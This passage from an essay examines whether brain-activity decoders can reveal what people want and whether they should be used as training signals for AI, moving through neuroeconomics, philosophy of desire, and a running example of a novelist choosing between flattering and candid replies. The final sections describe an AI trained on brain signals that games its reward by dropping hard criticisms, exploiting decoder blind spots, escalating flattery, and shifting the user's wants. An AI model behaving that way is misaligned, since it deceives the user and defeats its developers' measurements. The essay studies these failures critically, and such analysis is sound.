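Smith and colleagues defend a similar strategy in economics. They want to learn how brain responses relate to real choices, then use that relationship to predict what people would choose where no real choices are available, such as how much they would pay for a clean environment. Critics object that nobody can check a prediction about a choice no one will ever make. Smith and colleagues reply that economists face the same difficulty whenever they extrapolate to something they have not observed. They think reasonable confidence is justified if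 the relationship holds across many settings, including some close to the one of interest, and many of its predictions turn out to be right. They accept that the underlying assumption can be supported but not tested directly.

The assumption is that the relationship is stable:

P(wants it | activity, trusted setting) = P(wants it | activity, new setting)

It could easily fail for the writer. Suppose she wants half of the replies in both settings. With spreadsheets, activity rises for 80% of the replies she wants and 20% of those she doesn't, so a rise means an 80% chance that she wants the reply. With her own draft, activity still rises for 80% of the replies she wants, but praise also raises it for many she doesn't want, so it rises for 70% of those. A rise then means only a 53% chance that she wants the reply, and the developer could not have detected this problem from the spreadsheet data.

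Bernheim doubts that relationships between brain activity and choice are necessarily more stable than relationships in behaviour. The brain may have systems that are normally quiet but take over in unusual situations, and a model based on ordinary situations would leave them out. He compares this to having only some of a computer program's subroutines, without knowing which ones the program will use for a new kind of problem. Only experience can show which are more stable.

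A developer could get some of that experience by holding back whole topics, such as training on recipes and spreadsheets and testing on travel plans. A harder test would introduce the suspected bias on purpose. The writer could read solutions to maths problems, which she can check, with praise for her added to a random half of them. If the decoder scored the solutions with praise higher, the developer shouldn't trust it on her draft. Passing the test would be encouraging but not conclusive, because she may care far more about praise for her novel than for her algebra. The developer could also ask her about a sample of the comments on her draft a month later.

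### Three sources that make different mistakes

A decoder can help when the click and the statement conflict, even if it is less accurate than either. In an invented example, the click and the statement each identify the better reply 80% of the time, the decoder does so 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The developer chooses the reply favored by at least two of the three.

The click and the statement are both right in 64% of cases, and the decoder cannot change the result. They conflict in another 32%, where the decoder's vote decides. It is right in 70% of those cases, which adds 22.4 percentage points and makes the majority right 86.4% of the time. A decoder that was right only 60% of the time, which is closer to the fMRI results, would still raise accuracy to 83.2%.

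The developer can even estimate each source's accuracy without knowing any of the right answers. For sources i and j, let

c_ij = 2 × (share of cases in which i and j agree) − 1

If their errors are unrelated, and each source errs equally often whichever reply is better, the accuracy of source 1 is

1/2 + 1/2 × √(c₁₂ c₁₃ / c₂₃)

In the example, the click and the statement agree in 68% of cases, and each agrees with the decoder in 62%. The value of c is therefore 0.36 for the click and the statement, and 0.24 for each of the other two pairs. From these values, the formula correctly gives accuracies of 80% for the click and the statement and 70% for the decoder. This answers the calibration problem because none of the three sources has to serve as the standard for the others.

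However, the errors may well be related, because praise could sway the writer's click and raise her brain signal at the same time. The decoder could still be right 70% of the time overall but wrong in 90% of the cases where the click is wrong.

| Source | Right if errors are unrelated | Right if the decoder shares the click's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 80% | 80% |
| Statement | 80% | 80% |
| Decoder | 70% | 70% |
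| Majority of the three | 86.4% | 79.2% |

The majority is now slightly less accurate than the statement alone. The formula also gives wrong estimates, because it counts shared errors as evidence of accuracy. It estimates the decoder's accuracy at 85% and the statement's at 67%. In this case it also puts the click's accuracy above 100%, which would alert the developer, but a smaller overlap in errors might go unnoticed.

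The formula also assumes that the sources are right more often than wrong. The agreement rates would fit just as well if the click and the statement were right only 20% of the time and the decoder 30%, however implausible that is.

### What behaviour cannot reveal

A similar ambiguity affects every attempt to infer wants from behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved. They describe a person with two components. The reward function R represents what she wants. The planner p turns wants into actions, and it includes all her skill, bias and inattention. Together they produce her policy π, which is what she would do in every possible situation:

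p(R) = π

An observer who knew π perfectly would still have one equation with two unknowns, the planner and R. For any R, some planner turns it into π. For example, a planner could ignore what she wants and always produce π. More observations cannot help, because the observer can already predict everything she does.

Scientists often deal with competing explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. They show that three absurd accounts are among the simplest:

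- She wants nothing and acts as she does regardless.
- She wants exactly what she does at each moment, and is perfectly rational.
- She wants the opposite of what she does at each moment, and always picks the worst option.

They also show that any sensible account has a mirror image that is about as simple, in which the person has the opposite wants and acts against them. These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible account has the shortest program. They conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible accounts are more complex than the absurd ones, because a sensible account has to specify the size of every bias.

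The writer's clicks show how the ambiguity matters in practice. Suppose she picks the flattering reply in 73% of similar pairs, and that

P(picks flattery) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w + b))

Here w is how much more she wants the flattering reply than the candid one, and b is any extra pull praise has on her choice that isn't part of what she wants. Two rival accounts fit equally well.

| Account | w | b | Predicted share of flattering picks | Reply the AI should give |
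|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants praise and chooses well | 1 | 0 | 73% | Flattering |
| She wants candour, but praise sways her | −1 | 2 | 73% | Candid |

Only the sum of w and b affects her clicks. A million clicks would show that the sum is 1, but not the separate values of w and b.

Her request for candour doesn't show which account is right either, because asking is also behaviour. On the first account, she asks for candour because it sounds serious, and if she regrets her choice a month later, that could be embarrassment in front of her editor. Most people would find the second account more natural by then. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people routinely judge each other's wants and mistakes, and often agree. They conclude that people share assumptions about what wants and errors look like, which they call normative assumptions. They show that these assumptions cannot be learned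 from observation alone.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites this work in describing a difficulty with inferring goals from demonstrations of behaviour. Asking people to compare answers does not avoid this difficulty. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) notes that learning from human feedback requires a model of how people express their preferences, whether or not the developer states it. Using the usual reward model amounts to assuming that b is zero.

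### Does a brain recording break the tie?

Brain activity is part of the process that leads from wants to actions, so it could rule out accounts of what a person wants that behaviour alone cannot. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has very strong cards, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls, which ends the hand. Two opposite wants could explain her call. She may want the money and judge from her cards that she will probably win, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he will.

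If an observer could see the steps of Alice's reasoning, they might be able to tell whether she wants the money or wants Bob to win. If she estimates her chance of winning from her cards and calls when it is above 50%, she wants the money. If she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when it is below 50%, she wants him to win. But the observer would have to know that the quantity in her head is her estimated chance of winning, and nothing in her neurons labels it as that.

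An ideal recording of the writer would leave a similar question. Suppose it shows that activity in one brain region pushes her toward the flattering reply by 2 units, activity in another pushes her toward the candid reply by 1, and the difference determines her choice. On the first account, both influences are parts of what she wants. She enjoys praise, worries a little about seeming vain, and on balance prefers the praise. On the second account, the first region produces a temptation and the other represents what she wants. The recording lets the developer separate two influences that could not be separated using her clicks, but the developer still has to assume that a particular region's activity shows what she wants, instead of assuming that her choice does.

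Bernheim makes this point more generally. He writes a person's reported happiness as

h = R(u, s, E)

where u is her true well-being, s her brain signals and E her circumstances. The function R, which is unrelated to the reward function above, describes how she arrives at her report. Researchers can observe h, s and E, but neither u nor R. Any pattern of well-being is therefore compatible with any set of reports and recordings, given a suitable R. One could assume that reports rise with well-being and depend on nothing else. But then the reports alone would be enough to rank her circumstances, and the recordings would be unnecessary. Bernheim finds that assumption untenable anyway.

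Still, an assumption about a brain region could be easier to defend than one about a choice. If a region's activity tracked what the writer wanted across thousands of choices she never regretted, it would be reasonable to give that activity some weight when she chose between comments on her draft. This again depends on the relationship holding in the new setting.

### Noise in valuing and noise in choosing

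The strongest case for using brain signals against a choice avoids any outside standard of what is good for the person. Webb and colleagues divide each decision into two stages:

u = v + η

Here v is the value the brain gives an option at that moment, and this value fluctuates. The term η is noise that enters later, when the brain compares the options and carries out the choice. The person picks the option with the higher u.

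If η were always zero, she would always pick what she valued more at that moment, and inconsistent choices would reflect only changes in her values. If η is not zero, she sometimes picks the option she values less, which Webb and colleagues class as an error that leaves her worse off. If a brain recording could separate the stages, a developer could treat some choices as errors and discount them.

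Slips are also mistakes that a decoder can learn to correct. If they are random, a decoder trained on many choices would learn the values behind those choices and could then identify individual choices that conflicted with those values.

Webb and colleagues could not separate the two stages in their own data, because they had recorded brain activity before the choices and not at several stages along the way. A suitable recording would have to meet several conditions:

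- It would measure the value of both options during the choice itself, not minutes or hours earlier.
- It would separately measure the later stage, which Webb and colleagues place in parts of the parietal and dorsomedial cortex, towards the top of the brain.
- It would be precise enough for a single choice, with less measurement error than the noise it is supposed to detect.
- It would cover many repeated choices, so that researchers could tell lasting values from fluctuations.

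No method that works without surgery is both fast enough to follow a single choice and able to isolate the vmPFC. Electrodes implanted in both areas might let an AI detect when a person clicked on the wrong reply, but few people will have brain surgery for that purpose.

There may also be few slips to find. Webb and colleagues cite studies of perception, where there is an objectively correct answer, that suggest less than 10% of the variability in choices comes from the later stage. Suppose the writer values the candid reply one unit more than the flattering one on average, and the total noise in the comparison has a variance of 1, with a tenth of it from the later stage. If the noise follows a bell curve, she picks the flattering reply about 16% of the time. In less than a quarter of those cases, she still values the candid reply more at that moment, so her choice is a slip. In the rest,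 her values have temporarily shifted towards flattery, and by this standard she has made no error.

This is a serious limitation in the writer's case. If she values praise more while reading it, her click correctly reflects what she values at that moment, even if she later regrets it. The method would catch the times she meant to pick the candid reply but hit the wrong button, though an undo button would also let her correct many of those mistakes.

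### Are brain data relevant to preference at all?

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argue in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2011) that brain data have no bearing on economic preferences. As Pesendorfer puts it in *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, they oppose the claim that psychological and physiological evidence refutes standard economic models. On their view, a brain scan cannot contradict those models, because the models only describe people as choosing as if they were maximising something, and not what happens in the brain when they choose.

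An early Econlib review (2006) accepts the premise that findings about one subject cannot contradict claims about another. A study of cats, for example, could not disprove a theorem about prime numbers. But the review criticises Gul and Pesendorfer for coming close to settling the question by definition.

Bernheim agrees with much of their argument. He imagines a student who predicts very accurately which shoppers will buy milk by watching whether they reach for a carton. The prediction is useless because reaching is part of buying. Brain activity during a decision may be just as useless to an economist who wants to know how a tax affects purchases. He also points out that even if people always chose whatever produced the most activity in some brain region, this would not confirm the standard model, because any pattern of choices, including an inconsistent one, could fit that description.

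But he rejects the conclusion that brain data can never help. Economists sometimes lack the choice data they need, and brain responses might fill the gap. Some theories also make claims about how people think, and evidence about thinking can bear on those claims. In one experiment he describes, Costa-Gomes and Crawford recorded which numbers players looked up, and in what order, during 16 guessing games. The records led the researchers to reclassify how a sizable group of players were reasoning. The experiment used a computer display and no brain scanner, but it shows that evidence about how people reason can add to evidence from their choices.

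Bernheim's most useful suggestion for AI developers concerns people whose choices conflict. Suppose someone sometimes chooses A and sometimes B, but chooses B only when she does not know a relevant fact. Economists would normally disregard or reinterpret her choices of B. Bernheim argues that they should do the same if the fact was in front of her but she overlooked it. Evidence about her attention could therefore help decide which of her choices to count.

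For example, the writer might pick the flattering reply when she skims and the candid one when she reads to the end. If a brain recording showed that she had not taken in the comment about her second chapter, the developer would have good reason to discount her click. A decoder that detects such lapses could largely avoid the calibration problem, because researchers can train it on facts they can check. They can ask her afterwards what the reply said about the second chapter and compare her answer with the text. Eye tracking might detect the same lapses more cheaply.

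Bernheim would not let a brain signal overrule a consistent choice. If a person always chose A over B, no matter how or when she faced the choice, but a neural measure ranked B higher, he would assume that the measure did not capture something important to her.

Gul and Pesendorfer's definition of preference suits an AI developer less well than an economist who studies taxes. It equates what a person prefers with what she chooses, so by that definition the writer cannot be mistaken when she picks the flattering reply, and her regret a month later is irrelevant. A developer who wants the AI to be useful to her has to take that regret seriously, but can do so without using the decoder to determine what she wants. If the signals suggest that she missed the comment about her second chapter, the AI can show it to her again and ask which reply she prefers.

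## Which kind of wanting does a brain signal show?

The writer might choose praise because she enjoys it, because she feels drawn to it without enjoying it much, or because she has decided, after thinking it over, that she needs it from a reader. Even a brain signal that predicted her choices perfectly would not show which of these wants lay behind them. A developer has to know, because the right reply can be different for each.

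### Wanting without liking

In the 1980s most neuroscientists believed that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe the experiments that changed their minds. Rats can't report pleasure, so the researchers judged it from the rats' facial expressions. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do. When the researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the striatum, the rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. Yet they still licked their lips normally when someone put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food but did not increase their signs of enjoying it.

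Studies in people have found similar results. Suppressing dopamine reduces how much people say they want a reward, but not how much they say they like it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have too little dopamine, give milkshakes normal ratings even when they are too apathetic to seek out rewards.

Robinson and Berridge call the pull towards a reward "wanting", in quotation marks, to distinguish it from wanting in the everyday sense. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains the difference. Everyday wanting has a goal that a person can state, such as finishing a novel. "Wanting" is an urge that depends more on cues, such as the sight of a cigarette packet, than on a goal of this kind.

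In the most extreme experiment, researchers stimulated the amygdala of rats when they encountered a rod that gave mildly painful shocks. A rat normally avoids the rod after one or two shocks. The stimulated rats touched it repeatedly and climbed over a barrier to reach it, although they showed no sign of liking the shocks.

Robinson and Berridge use the distinction to explain addiction. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system react more strongly to cues associated with the drug, and the change can last for years. These people may feel intense urges to take a drug they no longer expect to enjoy and sincerely want to give up. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. Medication can cause similar urges. Up to 45% of Parkinson's patients who take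 drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, for example to gamble or shop.

A developer who treated such an urge as a preference would do harm. If a recovering gambler's brain responded strongly to betting advertisements, an AI trained on that response would learn to show him more of them.

The writer is not addicted to praise, but her valuation signal is ambiguous too. The ventral striatum is one of dopamine's main targets, so strong activity there might reflect attraction to the flattering reply rather than enjoyment of it. An fMRI scan doesn't measure dopamine and can't show which it is. The strength of the signal may also depend on how predictable the praise is, since rats are more attracted to a cue that is followed by a reward half the time than to one that is always followed by a reward.

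Wanting normally follows how rewarding something is, according to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review. The exceptions often involve artificial interference with dopamine or conditions such as addiction. For most people and most replies, then, a brain signal of wanting is probably a fair guide to liking as well. It is least reliable for people with compulsions, whom a developer has most reason to protect.

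### Dieters and the vmPFC

A person who resists temptation wants two things at once, so scanning her brain might show which of them the valuation signal follows. Hare, Camerer and Rangel (2009), in *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System*, scanned 37 people who said they were dieting. Participants rated 50 foods separately for taste and health. The researchers then asked each participant to choose between a food she had rated neutral on both and each of the other foods. She answered on a five-point scale from "strong no" to "strong yes", and the researchers carried out one of her choices at the end.

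Nineteen of the dieters considered both health and taste, and turned down most foods they found tasty but unhealthy. The other 18 chose by taste alone. In both groups, activity in the vmPFC rose with how strongly the person chose the food. It rose with both the taste and health ratings in the dieters who showed self-control, but only with the taste ratings in the others.

All 37 participants had said they were dieting, but the signal reflected health only in those whose choices did. It did not show a continuing preference for the diet in people who gave in to chocolate, or a hidden craving in those who refused it. The signal seems to follow whatever considerations guide the choice, whether those are the person's settled aims or a momentary impulse. If the writer clicks on the flattering reply, her vmPFC signal will probably also be stronger for that reply, so the developer can't use it to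 decide whether to believe the click or her request for candour.

Hare and colleagues also found more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC), on the upper side of the frontal lobe, when people controlled themselves than when they failed to. They suggested that this region brings long-term concerns such as health into the vmPFC's signal. A developer might therefore look in the dlPFC for signs that a person was trying to stick to an aim.

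That would be unwise, because this part of the study has not held up well. In *Can we have a second helping?*, Scholz, Chan and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with 80 people, using a plan they had registered in advance. They found no difference in average dlPFC activity between successful and failed self-control. They found one only when they copied the original method, which analysed just the most responsive point in each person's dlPFC. But that method also produced the effect in white matter, the brain's wiring, where there was no reason to expect it.

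The vmPFC results replicated better. Activity there again rose with how strongly people chose a food, whether or not they showed self-control. It also rose with health ratings in the 15 people classed as self-controllers, but not detectably in the other 65. However, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and the original study had not tested it. An effect can be equally large in two groups but detectable in only one. The more persuasive result is that, across all participants, the more health influenced a person's choices, the more it influenced their vmPFC activity, as Hare and colleagues had also found.

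A developer could use this result by checking whether the writer's signal rises with how useful the comments are or only with how flattering. That would help explain how she chooses, though her clicks on a few hundred replies should show the same thing.

### Is wanting a function of the brain?

Brain scans can't show which kind of wanting an AI should serve, or even which kind counts as wanting. Philosophers have several theories of desire, and brain signals play very different roles in them.

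The philosopher Timothy Schroeder gives them the largest. On his reward theory, which he developed further with Nomy Arpaly, to want something is for the brain's reward system to treat it as a reward, meaning as something that drives a certain kind of learning. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, explains how the system works. It constantly compares two quantities:

learning signal = reward received − reward expected

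A positive signal makes the person more likely to repeat what she did, and a negative one makes her less likely to.

If this theory is right, a recording of the reward system could detect desires at work, not just their effects. But the recording would be easy to misread. Suppose the writer expects a reward of 1 from a reply and praise gives her 3. The learning signal is the difference, 2. After a month of praise she expects 3, so the signal when she reads it is zero, although she wants praise as much as ever. In an experiment by Schultz and colleagues, monkeys' dopamine neurons first responded when juice arrived, but once the monkeys had learned that a light came before the juice, the neurons responded to the light instead. A developer who recorded the writer only while she read the praise would wrongly conclude that she had lost interest in it.

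It is also hard to tell what the reward system is responding to. Pober imagines Marge, who expects to hate frog legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. On Schroeder's theory, she may always have wanted things that taste like chicken without knowing that frog legs do. Similarly, the writer's reward system might respond to the flattering reply because it shows that somebody has read her closely, which a candid reply could also show.

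Pober thinks that the theory gets Marge wrong, since she seems to have acquired a desire for frog legs rather than always having had one. He therefore identifies desires with what the reward system expects to be rewarding, rather than with what actually proves rewarding. If the writer dreads the candid reply but finds it rewarding once it has helped her fix the second chapter, Schroeder would say that she had wanted something the reply provided all along, while Pober would say that she comes to want such replies only when her reward system learns to expect something good from them. The two versions disagree even more sharply about addiction. Arpaly and Schroeder argue that it inflates the reward a person expects from a drug without changing her desires, whereas Pober's view implies that her desire for the drug grows with the expected reward.

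The main objection is that the theory leaves out what most people mean by desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) points out that the theory implies a creature could desire sunny days without feeling good about them or being motivated to do anything about them, as long as sunny days drove the right kind of learning. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Three Faces of Desire*, a review of Schroeder's book, adds that "reward" in learning theory differs in meaning from the ordinary word, which implies something deserved or worked for.

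Schroeder replies that science can discover what a familiar thing really is. People recognised water long before they knew its chemical composition. Similarly, desire may be whatever causes the actions, feelings and thoughts we associate with it, which he believes is the reward system. His reply depends on a single system causing all of these, which other philosophers doubt. In their introduction to a collection of essays on desire, Lauria and Deonna call the idea that the reward system is the key to desire one of the field's dogmas.

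Even if Schroeder is right, the developer can't use the theory to decide which of the writer's desires the AI should help her satisfy. Her reward system probably treats both praise and progress on her novel as rewards, so she would desire both.

### Is wanting a disposition to act?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory of desire is that to want something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe will bring it about. A brain signal is at most a sign of that disposition, so the developer should ask what the writer would do in many different situations. She clicks on the flattering reply, but she may also pay an editor known for being harsh and never reopen the replies that praised her. On this theory, a signal is useful if it helps predict what she would do in new situations.

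Pober recounts an objection by Warren Quinn, who imagined a man disposed to turn on every radio he sees. The man gets no pleasure from this and can give no reason for it. He does not seem to want the radios on, although the theory implies that he does. The writer might similarly click on praise out of habit.

One reply is that wanting requires more than action. On holistic theories, a person wants something only if she has enough of the typical features of desire, such as taking pleasure in it, attending to it and seeing it as good. Brain signals of pleasure and attention could then be part of the evidence, but never enough by themselves.

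In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies drops the requirement of action and defines desire as a disposition to feel pleasure in imagining something. Under this definition, the developer would have to record the writer while she imagined getting candid comments or finishing a better novel, rather than while she read a reply. She might enjoy imagining candid comments and still wince when reading them.

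### Is it what a person endorses?

Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. He described an addict who craves a drug but doesn't want the craving to move him to take it. If he takes it anyway, he is acting on a desire he does not identify with. The writer may be in a milder version of this position, wanting praise but wishing it didn't sway her. On this view, a stronger brain response to praise is no reason to give her more of it, because the response may only show how strong a desire she has to resist.

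Critics object that a desire about a desire is just another desire, and ask why it should have special authority. The writer may have picked up her wish to be tough from other novelists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that people often have such desires only as a means to something else. She might wish she cared less about praise only because she is afraid of looking vain.

Frankfurt later answered that what matters is whether a person stands behind a desire wholeheartedly, without reservations that would surface if she thought about it longer. A developer could check this by having the AI ask the writer what she wants after she has read both replies, and again after she has revised the chapter. If she still asks for candour both times, that deserves more weight than a request she made before she knew how candour would feel.

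Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, defines a preference as a ranking of alternatives that takes into account everything the person considers relevant. The pleasure of praise counts, but so do the editor's deadline and the writer's confidence. A signal of pleasure is therefore evidence about one of the things she is weighing. The developer would be wrong to add it to her final ranking, which already reflects that pleasure.

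In at least some dieters, the vmPFC signal was not an all-things-considered preference. It combined taste and health in the dieters who controlled themselves, but it left health out in the 18 who did not, even though people on a diet presumably consider health relevant.

However, it is doubtful that people have such rankings. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that some options are too different to compare. A defender of Hausman's definition can accept this by allowing that a ranking may have gaps, some of which a person can fill by thinking. If the writer has not yet decided between encouragement and criticism, her brain contains no finished preference for a scanner to find, and the AI would help her more by explaining what each would involve.

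### When a sincere report is wrong

People normally have what philosophers call first-person authority about what they want. If the writer says she wants candour, others take her word for it unless they have a good reason not to.

Robinson and Berridge describe a study in which cocaine users could press one of two buttons for an injection. On one day, one button gave saline and the other gave a dose of cocaine too low for them to feel. The users said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they had tried the two equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine they described as a placebo, but did not work for a real placebo.

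The researchers could discover the mistake from the record of button presses alone, without scanning anyone's brain. The users were wrong about what they had chosen, and perhaps about what drew them to it, but the record did not show that they were wrong about whether they wanted to be using cocaine.

The writer's reports can go wrong in the same limited way. If she says she read the whole reply, or that the praise had no effect on her, she is describing facts that other evidence could contradict. But "I want candour" is partly a decision about how the AI should treat her. Evidence that she enjoys praise does not invalidate that decision, just as a patient's fear of needles does not invalidate his consent to an injection.

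Even for factual reports, a decoder would have to be very accurate before a developer should believe it over the person. Suppose that there are two possible answers, that her report is right with probability s and the decoder with probability d, and that their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the chance that she is right is

s(1 − d) / [s(1 − d) + d(1 − s)]

If her reports are right 90% of the time and the decoder is right 61% of the time, which is roughly what the snack experiment found for ratings and brain activity, she is still right in 85% of disagreements. If the decoder is right 81% of the time, like the one that read people's satisfaction with images, she is right in 68%. When they disagree, the decoder is more likely to be right only if it is more accurate than she is. A developer would also need to establish this without relying on reports of the same kind, which is the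 calibration problem.

A less accurate decoder can still give the AI a reason to check. If it suggests that a reply she rated as fine upset her, the AI can ask. She may say that the comment hurt because it was right, which neither the rating nor the recording would have shown.

### Nancy Smith's piano

A decoder can also pick up an intention before the person is aware of it. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?* (2025) describes Nancy Smith, who was paralysed from the neck down in a car crash in 2008. Years later, she joined a trial of a brain implant that let her play the piano again by imagining her fingers on an on-screen keyboard. She managed simple tunes such as "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", but to her the piano seemed to play itself. "It just seemed like it knew the tune," she said.

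Besides the usual implant in the motor cortex, Smith had one in the posterior parietal cortex, a region involved in planning. According to Richard Andersen, who led the trial, the system learned to detect her intention to play, hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously tried to.

There are good reasons to say that the intention was hers. She had decided to play the tune, the signal came from her own planning, and the notes were the ones she was trying to produce. The music felt automatic, but that doesn't show that somebody else was playing, since skilled pianists don't consciously choose each note either.

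Detecting an intention does not always entitle a device to act on it. Smith had already chosen the tune, so playing a note early did not pre-empt a decision. The writer, by contrast, is still deciding between two replies. If a device detected that she was leaning towards the flattering one and selected it for her, the leaning would be hers, but she would lose the time to reconsider. On Frankfurt's view, that time matters a great deal, because it is when she can side with one desire against another.

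In unpublished work, researchers at Synchron, a company that makes brain implants, found a signal that appears just before a user selects the wrong option on a screen. The device could correct the error before the user noticed it. This seems harmless when she has aimed at the wrong icon, and she could switch the feature off if it annoyed her. It would be much more harmful if the "error" were a choice the system had learned to expect her to regret.

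Asking users whether an action felt like their own may not be a reliable safeguard. Smith felt little ownership of notes that came from her own brain. Users may also feel ownership of actions that came from an AI. Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, asks whether people who hand over some control to an AI will find its actions alien or "just begin to feel that that was what they wanted in the first place". One volunteer who cannot speak already uses a chatbot with his Neuralink implant to suggest and draft replies. If he accepts a draft close to what he meant, he may later struggle to say how much of it he had meant.

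### Should an AI follow preferences at all?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI shouldn't take any kind of wanting as its final target, because a person's preferences change over time, depend on the context, and may have adapted to bad circumstances. It should instead meet standards that suit its role and that the people affected agree on. For a general-purpose AI, this means acting as a good assistant would. It would admit uncertainty about what the user wants, leave hard choices to her, recognise that her values can take priority over her immediate requests, and refuse to help her harm others.

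Preferences then become data, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that AI developers already use them this way more often than they admit. Raters who compare two answers usually judge how truthful or helpful each one is, rather than which they would like to receive.

This creates a problem for proposals to add brain signals to those ratings. A rater may enjoy a false answer while correctly marking it as false. If the developer adds the rater's valuation signal to her score, as Donoso proposes, the total mixes her judgement of the answer with a measure of how it made her feel. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of asking users whether they would enjoy an AI that writes copyrighted stories. Most might say yes, and their brain signals might be consistent with that answer, but this would not show that they would find such an AI acceptable after considering the effect on authors.

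Li (2026) makes a related criticism in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a research brief from the Technical University of Munich. Li draws on Edelman and colleagues' distinction between thin and thick values. A thin value comes with little explanation of why anyone should hold it and may have come from manipulation or addiction, while a thick value comes with a justification that others can examine. For example, "She prefers reply A" is thin, while "Comments on a draft should help the author improve it" is thicker, because people can ask whether a comment did help. A valuation signal is about as thin as evidence can be, since it is a number with no reason attached.

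Role-based standards can seem paternalistic. The writer may have had a terrible week and want encouragement, and an AI that insisted on being a stern editor would be a bad assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that respecting the user's values is part of the role, so she can ask for encouragement and get it. Deciding who should write the standards is harder. Li warns that asking communities to define them puts the work on those communities, and that the results may depend on how well equipped they are. Brain recordings don't help with this, because people's reactions to a standard don't show whether it is fair.

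Neural evidence could still help an AI perform its role well. A good editor notices when an author is confused or exhausted and adjusts how she delivers a criticism without withdrawing it. If an AI had a reliable signal that a writer was confused, it could explain its point about the second chapter again in simpler terms. If a signal suggested the writer was too tired to take anything in, the AI could offer to save the rest of its comments for the morning.

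## What happens when an AI is trained to produce a brain signal?

Suppose a developer rewards the AI for keeping the writer's confusion signal low. The AI could earn the reward by explaining its points more clearly, but it would be easier to stop raising difficult ones. The signal would then stay low whether or not she understood the problem with her second chapter.

Goodhart's law applies when an AI is trained to produce a brain signal. In its popular form, the law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. While a developer only observes the signal, it rises and falls for much the same reasons as when researchers tested it. Training changes the AI's replies, favouring any that raise the signal, for whatever reason.

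### Picking the best of 100 replies

Let v be the true value of a reply to the writer and s the decoder's score, both measured in standard deviations above the average. If the two have a correlation of r, then

s = r v + √(1 − r²) e

where e is the decoder's error. Suppose that v and e both follow a bell curve and are unrelated. The AI writes 100 replies, and the developer gives her the one with the highest score. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected true value of the chosen reply is about 2.5r.

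With r = 0.2, the gain is 0.5 standard deviations. A decoder this weak would pick the better of two replies about 56% of the time, the same accuracy that Levy and colleagues got when they used prefrontal activity to rank 20 goods. The winning reply scores 2.5, of which 0.1 comes from its value and 2.4 from error. The writer still gets a better reply than a random pick would give her, and with errors of this kind, choosing from more replies always helps a little.

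Real decoders also make large errors on some replies, which makes the outcome much worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the decoder gives one reply in 1,000 a score of 6 when its true value is −2, perhaps because the reply is full of startling phrases.

| Replies to choose from | Expected gain if all errors follow a bell curve | Expected gain with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
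| 100 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | −1.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.77 | −2.00 |

The developer would probably not notice the blind spot in testing. A test on 500 ordinary replies has a 61% chance of including none that the decoder misreads, and the misread replies lower the correlation across all replies only from 0.20 to about 0.18. The decoder's average accuracy barely falls, but the search keeps finding the replies that the decoder misreads.

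Reinforcement learning can find startling replies that earn a high reward faster than random sampling does, because each time it rewards one, the model becomes more likely to write another. Penalizing the model for drifting from its earlier version slows this down, but also limits genuine improvement.

### Fooling the decoder, pleasing the person, changing the person

A reply can get an undeserved score by causing the decoder to report a response that the writer's brain did not have. It can also produce a real response without serving her, as flattery does and as betting advertisements would for a recovering gambler. Finally, months of replies can change what she wants, until she no longer asks for candour. Better hardware would help only with the first problem.

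Ratings and clicks have similar problems, so it would be unfair to count all of these against brain signals alone.

| Failure | With ratings and clicks | With brain signals |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling the scoring model | A reward model can misjudge replies nobody has rated, but a click needs no decoding | A decoder can misread her response even to a reply she has read |
| Pleasing without serving | Flattery earns clicks and good ratings | Flattery can raise the valuation signal |
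| Changing what the person wants | Her later clicks reflect her new wants | Her later recordings do too |

Flattery is harder to correct when an AI is trained on brain signals rather than ratings, because a person can mark down a flattering reply she enjoyed but can't take back her brain's automatic response to it. Training on brain signals may also make the flattery more extreme. If the reward comes from the brain's learning signal, which fades once she expects praise, the AI would have to praise her more and more, or lower her expectations first, to keep earning it.

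A change in what she wants is the hardest failure to detect, because her clicks, statements and brain activity may all come to agree. Asking her a month later would not reveal it if she had come to like the praise. The developer would need a record of what she asked for before she started using the AI, and would still have to work out whether the AI had changed her mind by giving her good reasons or by forming a habit.

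### What training on approval has already done

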